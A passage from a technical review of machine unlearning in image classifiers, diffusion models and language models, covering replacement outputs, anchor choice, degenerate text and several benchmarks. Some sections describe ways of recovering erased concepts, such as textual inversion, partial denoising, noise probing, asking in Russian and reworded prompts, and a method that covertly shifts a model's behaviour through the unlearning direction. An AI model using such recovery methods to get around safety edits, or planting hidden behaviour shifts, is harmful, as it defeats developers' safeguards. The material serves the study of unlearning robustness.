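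That is a reasonable case if the purpose is to disable the model on certain inputs, but not if it is to hide that the model ever trained on them. A model retrained without automobiles gives most of them a strong "truck" score, so flat probabilities would mark automobiles as the deleted class. An even spread is therefore a side effect if the goal is to match a retrained model, but it is the result Jung and colleagues intend.

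### The commonest wrong class after relabelling

Habbati and colleagues published the fullest list of the classes that forgotten images are assigned to, based on a comparison of three versions of random relabelling. One version could change only the half of the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set (SalUn's rule), another could change a random half, and the third could change all of them. None of the resulting models still recognised the forgotten class.

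| Forgotten class | Commonest wrong class | SalUn's half | Random half | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Automobile | 83% | 89% | 91% |
| Automobile | Bird | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Bird | Cat | 88% | 84% | 65% |
| Cat | Deer | 84% | 66% | 87% |
| Deer | Dog | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Dog | Frog | 86% | 70% | 88% |
| Frog | Horse | 81% | 88% | 90% |
| Horse | Ship | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| Ship | Truck | 93% | 94% | 96% |
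| Truck | Airplane | 93% | 94% | 95% |

These predictions are very concentrated. Habbati and colleagues propose that the geometry of the learned features explains them. If it did, the classifier should assign forgotten images to neighbouring classes.

The classes in the table make that hard to believe. Automobiles were classified as birds and horses as ships, while retrained models classify automobiles mostly as trucks. Similarity should also be roughly mutual, yet automobiles and trucks weren't classified as each other. In all ten results, the wrong class is the next one in CIFAR-10's alphabetical numbering, with "truck" wrapping round to "airplane". If every wrong class had been equally likely to come top, the chance of this sequence would be about one in 3.5 billion.

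The simplest explanation is that the training labels weren't random. According to the paper, each image was given a wrong label drawn uniformly at random, but code that added one to the class number would produce exactly this table. The high percentages alone wouldn't establish that, because a slight bias shared by all the images can cause nearly all of them to be assigned to one class. The alphabetical order is much harder to explain any other way. Habbati and colleagues have archived their code, which should show how the labels were assigned.

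Their CIFAR-100 results point in the same direction. They removed ten of the hundred classes, and in six cases all three versions agreed on the commonest wrong class. All six were again the next name in the alphabet:

- Apples became aquarium fish (54% to 72% of them, depending on the version).
- Bicycles became bottles (48% to 70%).
- Lions became lizards (36% to 74%).
- Pears became pickup trucks (52% to 67%).
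- Roses became sea (31% to 42%).
- Tanks became telephones (50% to 70%).

In three of the other four classes, some forgotten images were assigned to a similar class. For dolphins, the most common wrong class was "whale" in two versions, with 26% and 31% of the images, and "elephant", the next class in the list, in the third, with 42%. Buses were split between "streetcar" and "butterfly", and maple trees among "willow tree", "oak tree" and "motorcycle". For clouds, the most common wrong class was "cockroach" in two versions and "shrew" in the third, neither of which resembles a cloud. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so the new label probably had a weaker effect and images could sometimes be assigned to similar classes instead.

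If this reading is right, all three versions trained on the same non-random labels, so their agreement is not evidence that random relabelling by itself favours particular classes. The main conclusion of Habbati and colleagues, that the choice of weights hardly matters, would still hold, because every version used the same labelling rule. But it would apply to relabelling with one fixed wrong class, not the method the paper describes.

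The case also shows a limit of the nearest-class test. A model that classifies nearly every automobile as a bird would give automobiles low "truck" logits and score badly, just like a model that scatters them across nine classes. A low score shows that a model lacks the reference's preference, but not whether it has a different one.

Similarity between classes therefore explains well which wrong class dominates in retrained models. It also explains much of what happens when the unlearning method doesn't choose a replacement class, as when Kodge and colleagues' edit made a model classify cats as dogs. When a method trains on replacement labels, those labels can override similarity almost completely. Several standard methods also assign forgotten images to the most similar class less often than the retrained model does. None of these experiments clearly shows an unlearning method strongly favoring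 a class that neither the retrained model nor the training labels favored.

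## Image generators: redirecting an erased concept to a generic one

Unlearning methods for classifiers rarely name the class that forgotten images should go to, whereas developers of image generators often fix the replacement, the anchor concept, in advance. A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step a network predicts the noise in the current image, given the prompt, and the model subtracts part of it. To redirect a concept, developers retrain the network until its predictions for the concept's name match the original network's predictions for the anchor. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the objective that many methods share as

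$$\min_{\theta'} \; \|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_a)\|^2 + \|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_n) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_n)\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the original network's noise prediction and $\epsilon_{\theta'}$ is the edited network's. The erased concept is $c_e$, the anchor is $c_a$, and $c_n$ is a neutral prompt. The first term redirects the erased concept to the anchor, and the second keeps the images for the neutral prompt unchanged. Many methods use one generic prompt, such as "a photo" or an empty string, as both $c_a$ and $c_n$.

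If the first term reached zero for every noisy image, the edited model would generate the same picture for the erased concept as the original model generates for the anchor from the same starting noise. The default is then a range of pictures. Redirecting 200 celebrities to "a person" gives all 200 names the same default, but the pictures can still vary as much as the original model's pictures of people.

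### Anchors in use

In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several common fixed anchors, including "a person" for celebrities, "art" for artists' styles and an empty prompt. How general the anchor should be is a matter of judgement. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* that "Barack Obama" could become "person", "African American" or "U.S. president", and they leave the choice to the user.

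Some methods match noise predictions, as in the objective above. UCE and MACE, two widely used methods, instead match vectors in the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. Chatthee and colleagues note that an erased concept and its anchor can be far apart inside the model, so mapping one fully onto the other takes large weight changes, which damage other concepts. Their method goes only part of the way. It makes the erased concept's vectors less similar to their old values, but penalises the model if the vectors lose more than 60% of their original similarity to the anchor.

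Redirection doesn't require new weights. *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies it while FLUX, a newer generator, generates an image. FLUX turns noise into a picture by following a predicted velocity, so at each step the method computes one velocity for the anchor and one for the erased concept, and takes the difference. It pushes the velocity for the user's prompt back along that difference only if that velocity points far enough towards the erased concept.

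### How the anchor affects other concepts

Bui and colleagues measured the damage from different anchors with a test set called NetFive, which has 25 ImageNet object classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. To find related classes, they used Stable Diffusion to generate 500 pictures of one object in each group, then checked which other classes an ImageNet classifier often included in its top ten guesses. For the English springer spaniel, the top ten included the Clumber spaniel for 315 of the 500 pictures.

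They then erased one concept at a time and used the edited model to generate 500 pictures of each of the 25. Their main score is the share of pictures for which the classifier ranks the requested class in its top five. They measure the damage to a concept as the original model's score minus the edited model's.

With an empty prompt as the anchor, erasing "English springer" reduced that breed's score to zero. The scores of the other dogs also fell sharply, while vehicles and most other distant concepts barely changed. The exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure on a roof that holds church bells), whose scores fell whatever was erased, even when it was Taylor Swift or Van Gogh. The original model drew both poorly, with scores of around 60%, compared with nearly 100% for most of the others. In a later version of Stable Diffusion, the two fragile concepts were "bell cote" and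 "projector". A concept's fragility thus seems to depend both on how well the original model could draw it and on how close it is to the erased concept.

The top-five score may understate the damage to other concepts, because a picture can get noticeably worse while the right class stays among the classifier's five best guesses. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that their stricter scores show weak effects on those concepts too.

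Next they kept the erased concept fixed and tried seven anchors for it:

- A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but also erased the least.
- Two unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt.
- The general category, such as "dog" for the English springer, still harmed related concepts and sometimes erased slightly less well.
- Of two closely related concepts, at least one preserved other concepts best in every group. "Clumber spaniel" worked well for the English springer, and "moving van" for the garbage truck.

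The best anchors are therefore near neighbours of the erased concept, like the classes that retrained classifiers assign to forgotten inputs. A generic anchor is not necessarily the least disruptive choice.

Choosing such neighbours by hand would be slow for a long list of concepts, so Bui and colleagues search for them during training:

$$\min_{\theta'} \max_{c_a} \; \|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_a)\|^2 + \lambda \|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_a) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_a)\|^2$$

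The inner step picks the anchor that makes the sum largest. Requiring a large first term rules out synonyms, because their pictures are too close to those of the erased concept. The second term is large for concepts whose pictures the edit is changing, usually neighbours of the erased concept. The outer step then trains the model to redirect the erased concept to that anchor while leaving the anchor intact. The search can also blend several concepts into one anchor.

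The first term alone would favour remote concepts as much as near ones, so the list of candidates is restricted to the 100 concepts with the most similar text embeddings. When ChatGPT supplied the candidates, the search redirected "church" to "chapel" and "shrine", and the erased objects disappeared from only 42% of the pictures, compared with 93% when the candidates were ImageNet's class names.

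In the main comparison, Bui and colleagues erased five of ten object classes at once and kept the other five. The table gives averages over four such splits.

| Method | Pictures without the erased object | Pictures with the kept object |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| ESD, which trains the model to steer away from the concept | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% |
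| Adversarial preservation, an earlier method by the same group | 96.1% | 79.9% |
| Searched anchors | 95.7% | 95.6% |

*SELECT* supports the same rule with other editing methods. Zhang and colleagues varied only the type of anchor for ten concepts. Anchors that overlapped with the erased concept suppressed it least, and remote anchors did the most damage to other outputs. The best compromise was a "sibling", a concept of the same kind that doesn't overlap with the erased one, such as a different breed when the erased concept is a dog breed.

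In a further test on nine objects, an automatic classifier still recognised the erased object in 46% of pictures with an empty anchor, 36% with a generic one and 0.5% with a sibling. The sibling version also had the model preserve some neighbouring concepts, which may explain part of the gap. The generic anchor did much better for celebrities. With MACE as the editing method, a face detector recognised erased celebrities in 2.5% of pictures with "a person" as the anchor and 1.6% with a sibling, and "a person" had a slightly better combined score for erasing the target and preserving other concepts.

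### Redirection and destruction

Some methods have no anchor, and their replacements come about differently. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) proposes two mechanisms. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes where the prompt steers the model, but the model may still be able to draw the concept. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers the model towards the concept, but the edit has made images of it improbable, so the model produces something nearby that is more probable.

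Destruction should give much the same replacement each time, whereas avoidance should give varied pictures. To test this, Lu and colleagues drew 25 pictures per concept at increasing strengths of erasure. Gradient ascent often converged on one alternative concept, as did the task-vector method, which trains a model to draw the concept more and then shifts the original weights the opposite way. Two versions of ESD produced more varied pictures: ESD-x, which changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u, which changes the main network.

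That is the most direct evidence of accidental output collapse in these image generators, but it is thin. Lu and colleagues show the consistency with example pictures. They use embeddings from CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to measure how far the average picture moved from the original concept. That distance can be the same whether the individual pictures are nearly identical or very different. They also concede that avoidance can yield a consistent alternative.

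The comparison is also confounded by the choice of anchor, which may explain the variety of the replacements as much as the mechanism does. ESD pushes the erased prompt towards what the model draws with no prompt, which is naturally varied. If the anchor were "Clumber spaniel" instead, redirection would presumably produce the same kind of dog every time.

Lu and colleagues have firmer evidence that the methods differ in how easily the concept comes back. They erased ten objects and three artists' styles, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried several ways of recovering them:

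- Textual inversion learns an artificial word from 100 pictures of the concept and uses it as the prompt.
- Completion has the original model do the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finish the picture.
- Noise probing adds extra noise at each step and keeps the picture that best matches the concept, out of 24 attempts.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and how often it recognised other concepts the model should still draw. The unedited model scored 78% in the completion test.

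| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | Completion | Noise probing | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO, which also trains against prompts that recover the concept | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
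| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All six methods look nearly perfect with ordinary prompts. The methods that best resist recovery of the erased concept also do the most harm to other concepts. STEREO is a mixed case because it resists recovery through an artificial word much better than recovery from a half-finished picture. In another test, the edited models filled in a masked part of a picture of the concept. A classifier still recognized the concept 62% to 69% of the time, but it also saw the unmasked part, so those figures are a poor guide to what the models drew.

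### Prompts that miss the default

Redirection depends on the wording of the prompt, and a default chosen for "vehicle" may not apply to "car". In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark to test this. They combined 79 everyday objects in 11 categories with optional words for size, colour and material. Each attribute has three values or can be left out, so every object has $4^3 = 64$ prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and the benchmark has 5,056 in total. They generated four images per prompt with each of six erasure methods, then used CLIP and three models that answer questions about images to check what the images showed.

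Erasing a whole category had little effect on models' ability to draw its members. In seven of the 11 categories, models treated with any of the six methods still drew members of the erased category for more than 80% of the prompts that named them. After "vehicle" was erased, CLIP found vehicles in 92% to 95% of the pictures generated from prompts naming types of vehicle, compared with 96% before. The rates were lowest for kitchen items and indoor objects, at 57% to 66%.

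CLIP's detection rate fell from 93% to between 23% and 34%, averaged over the benchmark's erase sets (each target and everything below it in the hierarchy). The rate was lowest for prompts close to the erased name and rose as the wording got further from it. For example, every method suppressed "bird", but the edited models all still drew a red bird.

Erasure also harmed concepts that the models should have kept. CLIP recognised them in 92% of pictures before erasure and in 53% to 67% afterwards, with the worst losses among the concepts nearest the erased one. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of over 100 concepts, also reports that erasure suppresses concepts outside the target and distorts their pictures. The average loss that Saha and colleagues found is hard to reconcile with Bui and colleagues' finding that distant concepts hardly change. NetFive's more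 lenient top-five score and the newer benchmark's longer prompts may each explain some of the difference.

Saha and colleagues also found that when a prompt gave an attribute to an erased object and named a second object without it, the attribute often moved to the second object. After "bench" was erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced wooden birds. As measured with CLIP, such transfers appeared in 35% of the original model's pictures, and the six erasure methods raised this by 17 to 26 percentage points. The edit had removed the bench but not its adjective, and maps of the model's attention showed the word "wooden" acting on the bird instead.

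Erasing an object's variants one after another, such as "red couch" and then "large couch", worked better than erasing them all at once. The models still generated couches after all 63 variants were erased simultaneously.

### Judging defaults from pictures

A classifier outputs a probability for "truck", but a diffusion model doesn't output the probability that it will draw a truck when asked for an automobile. That probability is a total over every possible picture of a truck, so researchers have to estimate it by generating sample images and having a person or another model label them.

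The precision of a measured share depends on the number of pictures sampled. For a share near 50%, the standard error is about two percentage points with 500 pictures and ten with 25. Samples can also miss rare outputs. If an edited model draws the erased concept once in a thousand attempts, a sample of 500 will contain no example about 61% of the time.

Classifier labels also introduce errors. The classifier that Bui and colleagues used ranked "cassette player" first for only 5.4% of the unedited model's pictures of cassette players, although it put the right class in its top five for 96.6%. The unedited model would seem to have forgotten cassette players almost completely if only the top guess counted.

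For nudity, which method did better depends on the detector's confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector flagged 5.1% of pictures from the searched-anchor method and 3.6% from the group's earlier method. At 0.5, it flagged 1.5% from the searched-anchor method and 1.7% from the earlier one. Artists' styles had no reliable detector, and Bui and colleagues avoided human judges as expensive and easily biased, so they relied mainly on CLIP's score for how well a picture matches its prompt. People might be better than CLIP at noticing that a set of pictures all show the same replacement.

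Most of these tests also check only whether the named concept is present. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) lists what evaluations increasingly cover: neighbouring concepts, combined prompts, paraphrases, and changes of style or context. None of these measures how varied the replacements are. When Bui and colleagues used UCE to erase all 25 NetFive concepts at once, it scored perfectly on erasure, but the classifier found the requested object in only 0.1% of pictures generated for 75 other concepts. The scores would have been the same whether the model drew one stock image, meaningless texture or a different wrong object each time.

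Measuring collapse would require counting how often each kind of replacement picture occurs. For methods with an anchor, the original model's pictures of that anchor are a natural baseline, because perfect redirection would reproduce their variety. If the edited model's replacements were much more alike than those pictures, the loss of variety would be a side effect.

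## Language models: what the generated text shows

Researchers have used a version of the anchor concept in language models since at least 2023. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) made Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter books by training it to continue passages from them as it would continue an ordinary story.

They had two reasons for avoiding gradient ascent. The first was that most words in the books have nothing to do with wizards. If a character says "My name is Harry", lowering the probability of "Harry" mainly makes the model worse at handling the phrase "my name is". The second was that after "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the model gives almost all its probability to "Ron" and "Hermione", so lowering the probability of "Ron" just raises that of "Hermione". This is an early description of the squeezing effect.

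Eldan and Russinovich instead wanted to train the model towards what it would have predicted if it had never read the books. They combined two approximations. For the first, they trained a copy of the model further on the books and compared its logits with the original's:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{base}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{base}})$$

The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers the scores of only those tokens that the extra training made more likely. It does little when the original model already gives a name a probability close to 1. It can also backfire. For example, if the extra training moves "Hermione" ahead of "Ron", the formula lowers the score for "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" on top.

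The second approximation replaces names and other distinctive expressions from the books. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 of these with ordinary replacements, such as "Jon" for "Harry" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". Eldan and Russinovich ran the original model on the altered passages, then trained it to make the same predictions on the unaltered ones. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) describes the model given the altered text as a teacher and the model given the unaltered text as its pupil.

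The training took about one GPU-hour. When asked who Harry Potter is, the new model generated the answer that he is "a British actor, writer, and director". In its generated text, his best friends were a talking cat and a dragon, and Ron and Hermione went to the park to play basketball. The model's scores on seven standard benchmarks fell by at most 2.3 percentage points.

These answers are wrong in different ways, so they don't look like output collapse. The probabilities for the next token look much more concentrated. Eldan and Russinovich tracked them for the prompt "Harry Potter studies":

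| Next token | Before | After 60 steps | After 80 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "magic" | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| "at" | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| "the" | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

Squeezing would have favoured the runner-up, "at", but "the" won, presumably because the training targets favoured it, much as replacement labels overrode similarity in image classifiers. Answers as different as "the sciences" and "the piano" both begin with "the", so concentration on one first token is weak evidence of collapse in the finished answer.

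In a blog post about the project, Eldan and Russinovich argue that the invented answers are not a by-product of unlearning, because Llama 2 often makes things up about unfamiliar names. Testing this would require a model retrained without the forgotten text, which nobody had because the original training took over 184,000 GPU-hours. Their explanation is plausible for the British actor but less convincing for the talking cat and the dragon, which suggest that the model still associated the name with fantasy.

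Later work also found that models could retain the books' content despite giving generic answers. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that after an attempt to unlearn Harry Potter, it was easy to get facts about him by asking in Russian. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) concludes that removing him is harder than reported. As with redirected image prompts, whether the model gave its default response depended on how the prompt was worded.

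### Degenerate text

Gradient ascent has no substitute answer to train towards, so the model can end up producing gibberish. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, measured how often this happens. They trained Llama 2 7B on TOFU's 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, had it unlearn 400 of these pairs, and counted how many of its answers to those 400 questions were gibberish. The table also shows how much of the wording of TOFU's answers the models reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1.

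| Method | Gibberish | Overlap with forgotten answers | Overlap with retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0% | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SCRUB | 45% | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| NPO | 24% | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| SCRN, which also uses the curvature of the loss | 11% | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| DareU, their own method | 4% | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
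| Refusal training | 0% | 0.03 | 0.80 |

The reference model was not trained on the forgotten answers but still reproduced 38% of their wording, probably because a good answer repeats much of its question. Zero overlap is therefore a sign of breakdown or refusal, not of perfect forgetting.

The paper reports zero spread between runs for every gibberish rate, but NPO's runs must have differed, because its exact rate of 23.58% isn't a whole number of answers out of 400. SCRUB's overlap scores varied enormously between runs, and its gibberish rate may have too.

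"Gibberish" also covers several kinds of failure. Gradient ascent typically repeated one token, and in one example a collapsed model's answer is just "keen" over and over. SCRUB produced scattered letters and punctuation. NPO began a sensible passage about civil engineering and then kept repeating a sentence about discipline. DareU listed six nearly identical geology titles. If "keen" were the answer to hundreds of different questions, it would be an attractor, but the loop about discipline is specific to a question about an engineer. The rates count broken answers but don't measure how similar they are.

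Lu and colleagues blame the unlearning objective. They used the original model's log-likelihoods to score three answers to a question about which of an author's books most shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. The correct answer scored −0.01, the retrained model's invented title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", scored −1.00, and the repeated "keen" scored −1.50. Minimizing likelihood would therefore favor gibberish over a sensible wrong answer.

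This explains less than it seems to, because gradient ascent lowers the probability of the recorded answer but doesn't score the text that replaces it. A more direct explanation is that unlearning damaged weights shared by all the answers, which fits the fact that the model fails just as completely on retained questions.

DareU scores each replacement answer with a classifier that estimates whose data it resembles, and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that don't resemble the forgotten owner's. On the radiologist question, the classifier gave the forgotten owner a probability of 0.28 for "keen" and only 0.006 for the invented title, so the sensible answer earns the higher reward. However, the classifier's probabilities sum to one, so the reward also favours answers that resemble some retained owner's data. If most answers came to resemble the same owner's data, that owner would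 become an attractor.

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, obtained nearly the opposite ranking to Lu and colleagues on newer Llama models. They scored each method by a classifier's average probability that its answers were clean text. On the 8-billion-parameter model, with 5% of TOFU to forget, gradient difference scored at most 0.06 and NPO scored 0.91. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, gradient difference produced no gibberish, while NPO produced it for almost a quarter of the questions. The models, forget sets and classifiers all differ, but a reversal this large suggests that the settings and length of training matter at least as much as the choice of method.

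### Suppression before breakdown

Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, tested the effect of training length on the unlearning of two political narratives. One presents NATO expansion as having forced Russia into war against Ukraine, and the other presents the United States as exploiting Taiwan and likely to abandon it. They collected answers in which a model endorsed a narrative and used them as its forget set. They trained four multilingual models of about 12 billion parameters with NPO and three versions of gradient ascent, two of which also trained on retained material. They saved each model every 10 steps, for up to 260 steps.

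Their test, called LENS, approaches a narrative from four distances:

- A direct prompt asks the model to explain why the narrative is true.
- An attributed prompt asks for the logic of commentators who believe it.
- A contrastive prompt asks for a comparison with a rival explanation.
- An abstract prompt removes the names, so that alliance A expands near B, and B attacks C.

Early checkpoints often still reproduced the narrative. Late ones avoided it mainly by giving degraded, repetitive or empty answers. The useful checkpoints came in the middle, when the narrative had become less common and the answers were still readable. A researcher who tested only the last checkpoint would therefore report a breakdown, even though stopping the same run earlier would have led them to report successful suppression.

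To choose a checkpoint, Makovska and Fletcher compute

$$\text{SCE} = s(1-g)^2$$

where $s$ is the fraction by which endorsements of the narrative have fallen and $g$ is the share of degraded answers. The penalty is necessary because an empty answer endorses nothing and so raises $s$. By this formula, a checkpoint that eliminates every endorsement but breaks half its answers scores 0.25. One that eliminates 60% and breaks a tenth scores 0.49.

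The selection is noisy. Each checkpoint gets only 15 test answers, so a single degraded answer changes $g$ by nearly seven percentage points, and the highest of up to 26 such scores will tend to be high partly by chance. The final evaluation uses 150 answers, but their prompts come from a pool that includes the original 15. An automatic classifier labels the answers and makes some errors. The formula also has no separate penalty for a fluent refusal, which Makovska and Fletcher count as a failure, so they report refusals separately.

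Some associations survived suppression. Models given only A, B and C could still name the real countries and supply the narrative that goes with them. The abstract prompt contains no request for those names, so a test limited to direct questions would miss this.

### Plausible wrong answers

A model can also lose a fact and still give a fluent answer of the right kind. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked several versions of Llama 3.1 8B for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi on a given date in 1975. The correct answer in the TOFU dataset is Hina Ameen.

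| Model | Name in the answer |
|---|---|
| Retrained reference | Anaya Jehangir |
| TULIP, their own method | Anaya Jehangir |
| Gradient difference | Hinaameer Ameen |
| NPO | HinaAmeen |
| SimNPO | Hina Ameen |
| RMU | Hina Ameen |
| LUNAR, which steers activations towards refusal | None, because the name "is not provided" |

Kim and colleagues attribute the leaks to how gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO penalise particular tokens. Once the model begins its answer differently, the rest of the sentence can still lead back to the name. RMU leaked the answer to some questions and produced degenerate text on others, which they attribute to its random direction.

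TULIP depends on a distinction between forming an answer and reading it out. To test this, Kim and colleagues ran the retrained reference on forgotten answers, one token at a time, and replaced its internal state at one layer with the original model's state from the same layer. The reference predicted 61% of the tokens correctly by itself and 100% with the transplanted state. The original model had therefore formed the answer by that layer, and the reference's later layers could turn it into words even though they had never learned the fact.

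The layer where formation ends varies by input. TULIP estimates it for each forgotten token by finding the earliest layer from which that token stays the model's top prediction. It then trains the internal state at that layer to be perpendicular to the token's output vector, and penalises changes to the states for retained text. The forget loss doesn't alter any later layers, so for that input they should still be able to produce a fluent sentence from whichever other name becomes the top prediction.

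This helps explain why the context survives. The question already gives the profession and birthplace and makes clear that the answer should be a name, and general knowledge supplies names common in Karachi. The reference's 61% shows how much of a "forgotten" answer a model can predict without having read it. The title "The X-Ray of Shadows" is an example.

The matching name is striking but is only one example. Both models started from the same pretrained Llama, so its existing tendencies with Pakistani names may explain the match. The statistical comparison is better evidence. Kim and colleagues tested whether each unlearned model differed from the reference in the probability it assigned to correct answers relative to wrong ones. When the models had to forget 5% of the authors, the average p-value was 0.89 for TULIP, 0.54 for LUNAR, 0.24 for NPO and 0.14 for RMU. A high value means the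 test detected little difference, but it doesn't show that the models were the same.

Turani and colleagues' method, GUARD-IT, changes the model's activations while it answers and leaves its weights unchanged. It stores average activations for groups of forgotten questions. When a new question resembles one of these groups, GUARD-IT rotates the model's activation away from the stored direction without changing its length. In all six combinations of Llama model and forget set, general performance stayed within 0.01 of the original and the clean-text score stayed above 0.80.

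They also replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse, keeping the same rule for recognising forgotten questions. With 1% of the authors to forget, overlap with the forgotten answers was 80% with the instruction and 50% with the rotation. The test for similarity to the retrained model gave p-values of 0.003 with the instruction and 0.77 with the rotation. Real refusals would overlap far less (3% for refusal training), so the model evidently often gave the answer anyway. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against this instruction than against refusals in general. With 5% to forget, the rotation's p-value fell to 0.0014, so the test distinguished it from the retrained model too.

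### Choosing the side effect

RMU can make a model forget without using a random vector. In *Beyond forgetting*, Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose that if developers push the activations for forgotten text towards a direction that represents a concept, the model will forget the subject and also show behaviour associated with that concept. They call this the controllable side effect hypothesis.

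To find such a direction, they train a linear probe to separate the activations of two contrasting sets of text, such as true and untrue answers. The probe's normalised weights form the direction $\lambda_W$. They then train the model to move each forget-set activation $\lambda^f$ to

$$\lambda^f + c\,\lambda_W$$

where $c$ sets the strength, while keeping retain-set activations where they were. A second version removes the part of the activation that lies along $\lambda_W$. A random direction serves as the control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any given concept.

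Two 7-billion-parameter models were made to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The figures are percentages of correct answers. Guessing would score 25% on the questions about hazardous knowledge.

| Model and direction | Hazardous knowledge | General knowledge | TruthfulQA, one correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
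| Zephyr, original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 39.0 |
| Random direction added | 25.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Truthful direction added | 28.2 | 54.9 | 44.9 |
| Truthful direction removed | 32.9 | 52.0 | 26.1 |
| Mistral, original | 55.7 | 59.6 | 28.2 |
| Random direction added | 25.5 | 53.6 | 28.6 |
| Truthful direction added | 25.0 | 53.0 | 34.1 |
| Truthful direction removed | 29.7 | 50.2 | 24.1 |

Adding the truthful direction caused about as much forgetting as adding a random one, and it raised the truthfulness score by 5.9 points in both models. Removing the truthful direction lowered the score. Removing a random direction caused hardly any forgetting, with Zephyr still answering 50.2% of the hazardous questions correctly.

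The effect on sentiment was larger. Before unlearning, Zephyr labelled 82.5% of negative film reviews as negative. After it unlearned hazardous knowledge using a direction pointing from negative to positive sentiment, it labelled only 43.9% as negative and 44.9% as positive. With a random direction, it labelled 77.1% as negative. In Mistral, the share labelled correctly fell from 95.3% to 55.4% with the sentiment direction, but only to 93.9% with a random one.

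The results support the claim that the direction matters. But film reviews and common misconceptions were not in the forget set, so these two experiments measure behaviour that spread to other inputs, not the default response to questions about pathogens. For anyone using the model to classify film reviews, the sentiment result is damage. Huu-Tien and colleagues also tested directions for refusal, bias, language and instruction-following, and they acknowledge that this control could be a hidden risk if someone misused it.

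### What the model ought to answer

If developers can influence the replacement, they have to decide what it should be. One option is an admission of ignorance, which is coherent and doesn't present an invention as fact. Eldan and Russinovich treated Llama 2's tendency to invent answers instead of admitting ignorance as a separate problem and left it for later work. Huu-Tien and colleagues describe ReVa, a recent variant of RMU that uses a refusal direction to make the model more honest.

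Refusals also take little effort to produce. *I'm not familiar with the name Harry Potter* reports that simple prompting can match fine-tuning on unlearning tests. The resulting claims of ignorance aren't always convincing. In one example from *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Llama 2 wrote that it had never heard of a magical device for time travel, but addressed the user as Hermione and added a wink.

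The main objection concerns privacy, because a special refusal makes it obvious whose data the developers removed, as Lu and colleagues point out. Lu's, Kim's and Turani's groups all want the model to behave like one that never saw the data. A model that did this perfectly would show no sign of the deletion, but it would also make things up. The retrained reference models in these experiments invented a book and gave an author a false name.

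A third proposal aims for fluent text that shows no knowledge of the subject, without requiring a retrained model. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, call their method Erasure of Language Memory. They argue that earlier methods lacked a clear target for the edited model's behaviour, and that disrupting activations leaves obvious artefacts. Their target comes from the original model's own idea of a novice:

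$$P_{\text{erased}}(X) \propto P(X)\left(\frac{P(X \mid c_+)}{P(X \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

Here $c_+$ is a prompt that presents the text $X$ as a novice's work, $c_-$ presents it as an expert's, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If a technical term has a probability of 0.30 after the expert prompt and 0.03 after the novice prompt, then $\eta = 1$ divides its weight by ten before rescaling. For smaller models, the method adds training on text generated from these adjusted probabilities, because the main objective alone could leave the output incoherent.

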